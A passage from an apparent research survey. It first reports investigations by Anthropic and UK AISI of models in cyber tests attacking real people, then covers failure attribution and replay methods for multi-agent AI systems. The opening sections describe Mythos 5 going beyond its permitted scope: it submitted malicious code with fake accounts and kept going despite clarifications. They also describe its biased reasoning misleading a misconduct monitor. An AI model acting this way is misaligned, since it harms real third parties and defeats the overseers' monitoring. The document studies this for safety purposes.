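After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. The result supports the permission account much better than the idea that Opus 4.7 mistook the company for a simulation, but it doesn't make the mistake about permission reasonable. In replays of key moments, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. When the researchers asked who had granted it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

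### AISI's replications

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in UK AISI's own tests. AISI reported in August that models had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 catalogued actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance, but the attempt failed.

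AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was still unsure in August at what point the agent had understood that it was taking real-world action. It therefore had no earlier explanation to withdraw when it published its full investigation on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, covered the nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise.

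In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI tested the effect of what the model knew. They created a compaction summary of the run, ending just before the model submitted its code. They replaced the software's original wording, which described real people as a "persona" or part of a "sim", with neutral language. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator providing the tool outputs, or asked it about the developer.

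With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it proceeded with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When they added a section instructing it not to attack, it proceeded in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every sample contained a completed harmful action.

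A summary that misdescribed the developer may have contributed to the original attack, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attack continued when the wording was neutral.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a single clear statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The statement's position may explain the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest tool output, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that also contained a plan for the attack. Anthropic's scope reminder also lost much of its effect when other text followed it.

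Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued in situations where they answered that continuing would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked instead whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was part of the exercise. The most common, with a rate of 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers use. Some arguments were circular. For example, one was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route the model had found must be the intended one. Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as evidence that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

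The researchers call this motivated reasoning, which is close to Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence of the task's influence than it seems. The developer was a real person, so the models had good arguments for that conclusion and needed bad ones only for the opposite. A stronger test would use a simulated person and a task that the model could finish only by concluding that the person was real. If the bad arguments then favored that conclusion, it would be much more likely that the task was driving them.

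### A monitor that believed the trace

Biased reasoning can mislead automated misconduct monitors as well as human readers. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with one of its offline monitors, which use a language model to check transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results. Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as permissible.

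Removing the trace is not a general solution. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor raised the alarm only because the trace identified the harm. The tool calls and results alone did not trigger it. Running the monitor both with and without the trace would have caught both incidents, but it would have required more computing and probably produced more false alarms.

### Why newer models behaved better

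Both organisations also ran newer models in simulated exercises designed to elicit similar behaviour. AISI used 100 scenarios and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. In September, Anthropic had counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
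|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both, but the sizes of the improvements differ greatly, probably in part because Anthropic used a wider definition. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the company warns against reading its rates as predictions. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of that model's runs hit the transcript length limit before the test ended.

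The behaviour isn't confined to Claude. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs. But it also correctly stated in 89% of them that its tool outputs were fabricated, so it may behave differently on the real internet.

A model's suspicions can distort the results of these tests. It may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks the systems are fake, because it expects to harm nobody, or better if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 wrote about the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while newer Claude models raised it much more often.

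XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares how Anthropic and AISI interpret the improvement in their October reports. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

In the most relevant experiment, from Anthropic's September assessment, researchers took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it on more tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. They then measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average score was about 5.2 before the extra tasks and 2.8 after them, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

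The comparison is good evidence that training can reduce measured bias, because both versions came from the same starting point. It doesn't settle the disagreement, since the extra tasks may have taught the model to recognise alignment tests. Researchers could compare only the runs in which neither version mentions a test, but a model may suspect one without mentioning it.

### Causes outside and inside the models

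The best-established causes were outside the models. Without internet access, no model could have reached a real system, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented its incidents. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that recent cases at several organisations involved different failures, but all involved a lack of monitoring.

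Faulty exercises also contributed. XenoSpectrum reports that in some of AISI's tests, the instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack it anyway in 7 of 10 runs. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. That model never described its environment as a simulation, though it treated the outside systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

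Anthropic tested whether the lack of a way out contributed to the internal research model's attack. The researchers gave the model a command for ending an impossible task and promised no penalty for using it. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target. This is one of the clearest causal results in the investigation, though it doesn't excuse the attack.

The experiments on the models' internals support different explanations for different incidents. Opus 4.7 acted on an unfounded assumption that it had permission. The evidence on Mythos 5 points to biased reasoning and recklessness. The researchers did not establish that Mythos 5 secretly knew it was on the real internet, and they found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

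Why Mythos 5 reasoned this way is still unknown. Anthropic searched the model's training episodes for milder examples, in which it recognised a constraint and then justified bypassing it. These appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate would probably have risen if training had directly rewarded the habit.

The researchers also looked for reckless or dishonest acts that a model had excused by saying its environment was simulated. They found these in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer tasks whose intended solution was no longer available. The environment really was simulated in those cases. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. But the rate of these acts doesn't explain why Opus 5 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the later tests.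 In the group of tasks where the problem was concentrated, the rate late in training was 0.21% for Opus 5 and 0.14% for Mythos 5.

A more promising lead is Anthropic's decision to leave out a few early training tasks for teaching appropriate limits. Before release, it trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and another without them, and it released the second because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably made the model worse. The later experiment supports this, since adding such tasks lowered the bias score. But the tasks could reduce the problem even if leaving them out didn't cause it. Several older Claude models also had worse bias scores than Mythos 5, so the score alone can't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly.

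Anthropic reports no definitive root cause, and AISI lacked the information about training needed to look for one. Both had a stake in the result, since Anthropic made the model and AISI ran one of the tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to confidential information and staff, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR's separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much more limited. It relied solely on the August risk report it was reviewing, so it can't serve as an independent check on the incident findings.

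## Finding the responsible agent from the log

Anthropic and AISI knew from the start which model had acted in the incidents they investigated. When several agents share a task, investigators first have to work out which of them went wrong. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact, a misdirected message or a bad tool call can spread from agent to agent until the original mistake is hard to find. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible. The easiest way to attempt it is to read the log or have a judge model read it.

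### What the log contains

In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator splits the task and decides which agent acts next. The other agents specialise in work such as searching the web, writing code or checking results. They take turns, so the log is a numbered list of steps, each with an agent's name and its output.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, record much more than the agents' outputs. A small program between the agents and their language models copies every request and response. For each step, the log contains everything the agent received, including its instructions and the earlier messages it could see, as well as its output and the raw results from any tools. A header gives the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code.

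Their sample log shows why the inputs matter. A first-time visitor wants a three-day plan for Walt Disney World. A planner divides up the work, a search agent looks up parks and tickets, the planner drafts an itinerary, and a verifier calls it feasible. The verifier's input shows that it had to judge whether the plan would work for a family, which the user never mentioned. From its output alone, the verifier seems to have checked the user's request.

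### Failures between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 150 logs and sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure, a classification they call MAST. The kinds fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. To find out whether people would apply the categories in the same way, the researchers measured agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa:

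κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. The annotators' kappa was 0.88, which is high. The full dataset has more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled them. The kappa is therefore good evidence that people can use the categories consistently, but weaker evidence that the labels in the full dataset are right.

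The table applies six of the 14 kinds to the theatre tickets. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents the shares as rates for its own agents, but they are identical to those Cemri and colleagues published earlier.

| Kind of failure | Share | Example with the tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The user wants a total and gets a list of prices |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The search agent doesn't know whose price to find, and guesses |
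| Withholding information | 0.8% | The search agent finds both prices but passes on only one |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The calculator receives £17 and uses £12 anyway |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | The orchestrator answers before the checker has replied |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The checker approves £41 |

Withheld information looks rare, but it is also hard to see in a log because, unlike a wrong approval, a message that was never sent leaves no entry.

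Finding one of these failures in a log doesn't show that it caused the bad outcome. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compares failed and successful runs for three models. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it is a useful warning sign for that model. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 94% and 50%, so an investigator would need some further reason to blame incorrect verification for a failure.

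MAST also assumes that the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people or organisations and keep private records. Some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise there as failures of a shared process. Other failures are new, such as when an agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs. Attribution is likely to be harder in such systems, because there may be no investigator who is allowed to see every agent's log.

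### Two rules for assigning responsibility

Most later work uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let F(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step t had acted correctly instead of making its mistake. The mistake at step t is a decisive error if

F(τ) = 1 and F(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

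A run can contain several decisive errors. The root cause is the earliest:

t* = min {t : the mistake at step t is decisive}

The responsible agent is whichever one acted at step t*.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent fails to catch it, and that agent is then responsible.

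The two rules can give different answers for the same run. In this invented log, a user wants to know what three adults pay:

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Requests the adult price, a total for three, and a check against the price list |
| 2 | Search agent | Reports £12 as the adult price, and a £5 booking fee |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out 3 × 12 + 5 = 41 |
| 4 | Checker | Approves £41 without opening the price list, and sends it to the user |

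The calculator made no mistake, given what it received. If the search agent had reported £17, the total would have been £56, so step 2 is decisive. Step 4 is also decisive, assuming a rejected total goes back for correction. The search agent is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule, which treats the earlier decisive step as the root cause. The checker is responsible under Chen and colleagues' rule, because the answer could still have been corrected until the checker approved it.

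Without a checker, the search agent would be responsible under both rules. Adding a checker shifts responsibility away from the search agent under Chen and colleagues' rule, even though that agent behaves the same way. This is reasonable if a developer wants to know which safeguard failed, but it would be misleading if the developer is counting how often the search agent gets prices wrong.

Both rules are less exact than they look. Zhang and colleagues' rule depends on a run that never happened, which annotators normally have to imagine. Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires every possible continuation to fail. Since a language model always has some small chance of correcting an earlier mistake, the definition taken literally would shift responsibility towards the end of almost every log. The agents' assigned roles prevent this, but in many systems nobody has written down which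 agent was supposed to check what.

### Who&When and the first judge models

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for the task, Who&When. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems, and experts labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step. The shorter logs average about 9 steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled. The longer ones average about 29 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with a fixed orchestrator and specialists.

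They tried three ways of prompting a judge model to find the agent and step responsible for the failure. In all-at-once prompting, the judge receives the whole log and names both. In step-by-step prompting, it receives one more step at a time and stops when it labels a step as the mistake. In binary search, it selects which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the selected half until one step is left.

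Each method has a weakness. A judge that reads the whole log at once may lose track of details if the log is long. One that reads step by step has to judge each step before seeing its consequences. Binary search needs few questions, but one wrong answer discards the half of the log that contains the error. A log of 32 steps takes five questions, so a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time would find the faulty step in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of cases.

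The best method in 2025 named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. A random guess at the step would be right about 11% of the time in a nine-step log and 3% in a 29-step log, so the judges were not much better than chance at finding the step.

### Current scores

Those figures are out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on part of Who&When in October 2026, using only prompting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with one small open model for comparison.

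| Judge model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 12.7 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |

Opus 5 named the right step in 50.79% of the short logs and 35.71% of the long ones, which fits 32 of 63 logs and 10 of 28. With so few logs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 39% to 63% for the short logs and 21% to 54% for the long ones. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one log on the long logs, and GPT-5.6 Terra beat it by only one on the short logs. The table is good evidence that judge models have improved a great deal since 2025, but it can't show which of the newest is best. The labels have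 also been public since 2025, so some of the models may have seen them in training.

No small model that Zheng and colleagues prompted in this way got more than 3 of the 28 long logs right, while the closed models got between 7 and 11. Even so, they read the scores more pessimistically, seeing no clear trend with capability and saying that the closed models only modestly outperform much smaller ones on these logs. They then ask whether the small models' activations contain the answer even when the models don't give it.

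The agent scores also need careful interpretation, because a judge gets credit whenever the step it picks belongs to the right agent, even if the step is wrong. In a team with only a few agents, that happens often. Opus 5 found the right agent in 82% of the long logs, but even Qwen2.5-7B, which never found the right step, found the right agent in 46% of them. Chen and colleagues found that about half of all failures in their own logs came from agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise deal with the outside world, so a judge could do fairly well just by picking those agents.

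### What full records add

All scores on Who&When come from logs that contain only outputs. Chen and colleagues examined the benchmark's 184 failures and concluded that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them from such logs. Some of the benchmark's labels are presumably unreliable for the same reason.

Suppose the search agent in the ticket log correctly lists both prices, but the calculator still uses 12. The calculator may have picked the wrong price, or the surrounding software may have cut the message short before passing it on. The outputs would be the same in both cases, but a record of the calculator's input would show which one happened.

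To measure the benefit, Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures from three systems, including SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose parts they treated as separate components. They used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it tools to open individual steps, so it didn't have to read the whole log at once. Then they removed parts of the record.

| What the judge receives | Right agent | Right step |
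|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No header (task, prompts, tools, code) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The researchers report a 76% relative gain in finding the step, which is an absolute gain of 13 percentage points from a low starting level. Part of the gain may come from giving the judge the task description, which is in the header and usually in the inputs. A judge with outputs only may have lacked the exact task, whereas the usual prompt for Who&When includes the problem. Still, removing the inputs alone lowered the score by 11 points, even though the judge still had the task from the header. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might be better at guessing the missing inputs or at using them when it has them.

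These judges also had a reference answer or test result. Without it, their accuracy fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. People investigating a real failure often know that something went wrong but not what the right result would have been.

Mistakes near the beginning were the hardest to find. On Magentic-One, the judge found the right step for 52% of the failures that originated in the last third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first third. But most of that system's failures originate early, when the orchestrator plans the task. A bad plan can look sensible until a later step depends on it, and by then the log contains a more visible mistake for the judge to pick.

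### Models trained for attribution

Researchers can train a small model on labelled failures instead of prompting a general one. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with fewer than 10 million parameters, not counting a separate language model that turns each step's text into a list of numbers.

ASCon combines each step's numbers with those of the steps just before and after it. It uses separate weights for the two directions because earlier steps show what the agent had to work with and later ones show what resulted from its action. It merges each agent's steps into a summary of that agent's behaviour, giving more weight to the informative ones. It then feeds the summary back into the agent's individual steps, so that an action that would be normal for a search agent can count as suspicious for a checker. It gives every agent and every step a probability of being at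 fault and picks the highest of each. It makes the two choices separately, so it can name one agent and a step taken by another.

On 790 test logs from the TracerTraj dataset, ASCon identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. The best competing method reached 75.2% and 52.7%. But ASCon was trained on logs from the same dataset, and its accuracy fell to 45.7% and 20.1% on Who&When without further training. Most of what it learned seems to have been specific to the systems or the kinds of mistake in TracerTraj.

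ASCon was more useful for helping a larger model than on its own. When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's probabilities to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt, the larger model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, far above what either model achieved alone. Gemini-3.1-Flash improved from 22.8% to 36.4%. This is probably because the steps ASCon rates most suspicious often include the responsible one even when it isn't ranked first, so the larger model can choose from a short list.

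Identifying what kind of mistake an agent made is harder than identifying which agent made it. On another benchmark, Aegis-Bench, where a log can contain several faulty agents, ASCon's F1 score was 86.5 out of 100 for naming them but 31.8 for matching each one with its kind of failure. On Who&When, its score for the kind of failure was 7.4, and the best combination with a larger model reached 15.6. Identifying the kind of failure matters more to someone who wants an explanation, but no method in the comparison did it well.

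The source of the training labels may be part of the problem. *AgenTracer* (2026), which introduced TracerTraj, labels failures automatically by replaying runs and injecting faults into them. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses injection on a larger scale. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then introduces a mistake, which has produced 12,326 failed runs. The advantage is that the location of the mistake is known. But as with the planted errors in reasoning traces, an artificial mistake may be easier to notice than one a model makes itself. The method also builds in one of the two rules for responsibility. If a program makes the search agent report £12 and the checker then approves the total, the label is the search agent, and a judge that names the checker is wrong by definition.

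### Disputed labels

Benchmarks with a single right answer for each failure assume that experts would agree on it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 289 failed runs, again from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, the program that assembles teams. Three experienced engineers independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, which took about half an hour for each long log. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, while 27.8% were marked by two and 56.1% by one.

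Some disagreements come from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In an example from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and treats an early attempt to write code as the mistake. Another considers the code a reasonable start and places the failure later.

The figures probably overstate how much experts disagree about root causes. The engineers could mark as many steps as they liked, with no rule for deciding which ones counted. A strict annotator and a lenient one would produce many steps marked by only one of them, even if they had the same root cause in mind. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one agent and one step under an explicit rule, and they agreed much more often. Before discussing the difficult cases, they scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. They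 were still far from unanimous, and they negotiated a consensus on the final labels.

Coarser questions produce better agreement. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a programming benchmark into broad categories, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task, and reached a kappa of 0.929. The best judge model, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, came close to the human result, at 0.833. Weaker judges were consistently biased towards blaming the task for the agent's mistakes.

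In and colleagues argue that judge models looked bad at attribution only because benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong. They had each judge model answer three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared that ranking with one based on the engineers' votes, instead of checking for one step. A score of 1 means the two rankings have the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs, where random choices would score 0.31, and 0.44 on the long ones, where random choices would score 0.13.

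They are right that a single label is unfair to a judge that picks another defensible step. But their measure gives credit for finding any step that at least one engineer marked, so a good score doesn't mean that the judge can find the root cause. A score of 0.44 on the long logs also leaves plenty of room for real mistakes. They note that repeated answers from one model differ in much the same way as the engineers' did, and take this as a sign that the model captures several perspectives, but a model that is unsure would also give different answers.

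Asking several different models is a better way to use the disagreement. Taking one answer from each of three models, with at least one from a different developer, scored up to 0.50 on the long logs and 0.82 on the short ones, better than taking three answers from any single model. In *MAESTRO* (2026), different judge models sometimes disagreed about the cause of a failure even when they had identical inputs and definitions, though they had little evidence because they saw only the final response and the correct answer.

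### Failures with several causes

Some failures have no single root cause. Suppose the ticket log has no checker and the calculator also forgets the booking fee, so the user gets an answer of 3 × 12 = £36. Correcting only the price would give £51, and adding only the fee would give £41. Since neither correction alone gives the right total of £56, neither mistake is decisive, and nobody is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule, although two agents were at fault. In a benchmark that allows only one responsible agent per failure, this case would have to be dropped or labelled arbitrarily.

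A system can also fail when no agent makes a mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites older research on accidents caused by interactions between parts that each worked as designed. In the ticket example, the orchestrator might request "the ticket price" because its template has no field for customer type. The search agent returns the lowest price on the page, as instructed. The calculator multiplies correctly, and the checker confirms that £12 appears on the price list. A judge model that has to name an agent will still name one of the four. Replacing that agent with a more capable one might not help, because none of them is instructed to match the price to the customer.

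## Replaying multi-agent runs to test who caused the failure

A judge model can read a log and identify an agent as the likely cause of a failure, but the log doesn't show what would have happened if that agent had acted correctly. Investigators can test this by going back to a point in the run, correcting what one agent did, and letting the others continue. This is similar to resampling a single model's transcript, but a multi-agent run is harder to restart because its state is spread across the agents' conversations, their tools and any files they have changed.

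### Correcting one step and carrying on

Suppose an investigator suspects that the search agent caused the failure in the ticket log. The investigator restores the system to the moment before the search agent reported £12, replaces that report with one giving the correct adult price of £17, and lets the calculator and the checker continue. They repeat this many times and count how many runs end at £56.

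The replays need a control, in which the investigator restores the same state, leaves the £12 in place and lets the same agents continue:

effect(t) = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t left wrong)

If half of the uncorrected replays also reached £56, the original failure was partly bad luck, and a few successes after the correction would be weak evidence that the search agent caused it.

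The corrected report should still appear under the search agent's name. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which researchers moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory. Models then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The other agents could therefore treat the corrected report differently if it seemed to come from another source.

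In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the suspect agent act again, so nobody has to know the right action or write a correction. The test fails if the agent always makes the same mistake. For example, a search agent that always picks the lowest price would report £12 again.

Rerunning an early step also reruns every later agent, and those agents may act differently the second time, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which rerunning still has a detectable effect, which he calls the point of commitment. In his example, a support agent reads a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund one step later. The method attributes the failure to the decision because the outcome is already settled by the time the agent issues the refund.

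### What investigators can and can't restore

An ordinary log is not enough for a replay. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, couldn't use the published Who&When logs because these contain only the agents' messages, so they ran the tasks again to collect new failures and saved a checkpoint at every step. A checkpoint has to include each agent's message history and settings, the browser's history, and the contents of files and databases. Running programs also have their own state, such as open connections.

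Even a carefully made checkpoint can omit information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same checkpoint always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The checkpoints had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

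Comparing two restored copies would have missed this fault, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing a restored run with the original, uninterrupted one. The differences never changed the final result in their experiment, but they didn't test whether such differences would change what a model does. An investigator who only wants a success rate doesn't need identical replays, as long as the restored system succeeds about as often as the original would.

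An investigator can't keep everything the same when replaying a run. A live website may have changed its prices or sold out. A person who answered an agent's email may answer differently next time, or not at all. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input, even at a temperature of 0, because the provider's rounding depends on how many requests it processes together. Replaying actions with real effects is a worse problem, since repeating a booking could buy three more tickets. Shah uses imitation tools and leaves real side effects out of scope.

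An investigator can record the website's responses and replay them, but only until a corrected agent visits a page that the original agent never opened. A language model can also simulate the website or the other person, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Correcting the conversation doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agents have put three child tickets in the basket, changing an earlier message to say "adult" leaves the basket wrong. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to replay the run from a point before the tickets were added. The effects of earlier actions can be large. In ChainSWE, a programming benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier repairs.

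### Three corrections and two verdicts

Suppose a planner asks for "the ticket price" without mentioning that the customers are adults. The search agent reports £12, and the checker approves £41. When the investigator restores any of these three steps and leaves the mistake in place, 5% of replays end at £56. These are the invented results of correcting one step at a time:

| Correction | Replays that succeed |
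|---|---|
| Planner asks for the adult price | 85% |
| Search agent reports both prices, with labels | 50% |
| Checker compares the total with the user's request | 75% |

All three corrections help, so the verdict depends on how much a correction must improve the result for the error to count as decisive. It also depends on whether the investigator blames the earliest decisive step, as Zhang and colleagues do, or the step after which the run could no longer recover, as Chen and colleagues do.

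| Success rate required | Decisive steps | Earliest decisive step | Last chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Planner, search agent, checker | Planner | Checker |
| 70% | Planner, checker | Planner | Checker |
| 80% | Planner | Planner | Planner |
| 90% | None | Nobody | Nobody |

Neither rule ever attributes the failure to the search agent, although it supplied the wrong price. The search agent's result also depends on what counts as a correct action. More replays would have succeeded if the investigator had made it report only the adult price, but it had no way to determine that the customers were adults.

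These percentages would take many replays to establish. With 20 replays per correction, the 10-point gap between the planner and the checker has a standard error of about 13 points. The gap would be twice its standard error with about 125 replays per correction.

### Testing a diagnosis with DoVer

Ma and colleagues built DoVer after re-examining 29 Who&When failures and finding the expert labels uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible mistakes. In seven, the researchers saw no clear error at the step the experts had marked.

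DoVer uses a language model to split a log into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, the model proposes which step was faulty and writes an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions. DoVer restores the checkpoint, inserts the edit and runs the system three times. It counts the diagnosis as validated if at least two runs succeed. If fewer succeed, another model judges whether the agents carried out the edit and made progress. DoVer counts the diagnosis as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little progress.

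The main tests used Magentic-One on tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks for AI assistants. The researchers also tested a different system on GSMPlus, a set of maths problems.

| Tasks | Edits tested | Successful replays | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
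| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The remaining diagnoses were partially validated, meaning the edit produced measurable progress but too few successes. For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two methods applied only at the end of the run. One revised the final answer, and the other gave the agents feedback and another round of work. Neither repaired any of the 26 failures on the mixed GAIA tasks.

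This shows that going back into a run can help where a late correction doesn't, but neither method included a rerun from the suspect step without an edit. Some of DoVer's successes may therefore have come from the second attempt rather than the correction. The 49% on GSMPlus is especially hard to interpret because the system initially failed only 214 of 2,400 problems and might have solved some of those on a second try without the correction.

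Three replays is also a small sample. In the ticket example, DoVer's rule would validate the planner diagnosis 94% of the time, the checker diagnosis 84% and the search agent diagnosis 50%. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each repair the same run, so they accept that more than one diagnosis can pass. They measure repairs instead of agreement with a single expert label.

DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages. If the search agent misread a page, DoVer can add an instruction to look again but can't correct the agent's report. A successful replay would show that a clearer instruction helped, even if nothing was wrong with the original one.

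The inconclusive cases can still help developers. In one, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. The researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs. DoVer could then repair three GAIA runs that had been inconclusive.

### Training a model on replayed failures

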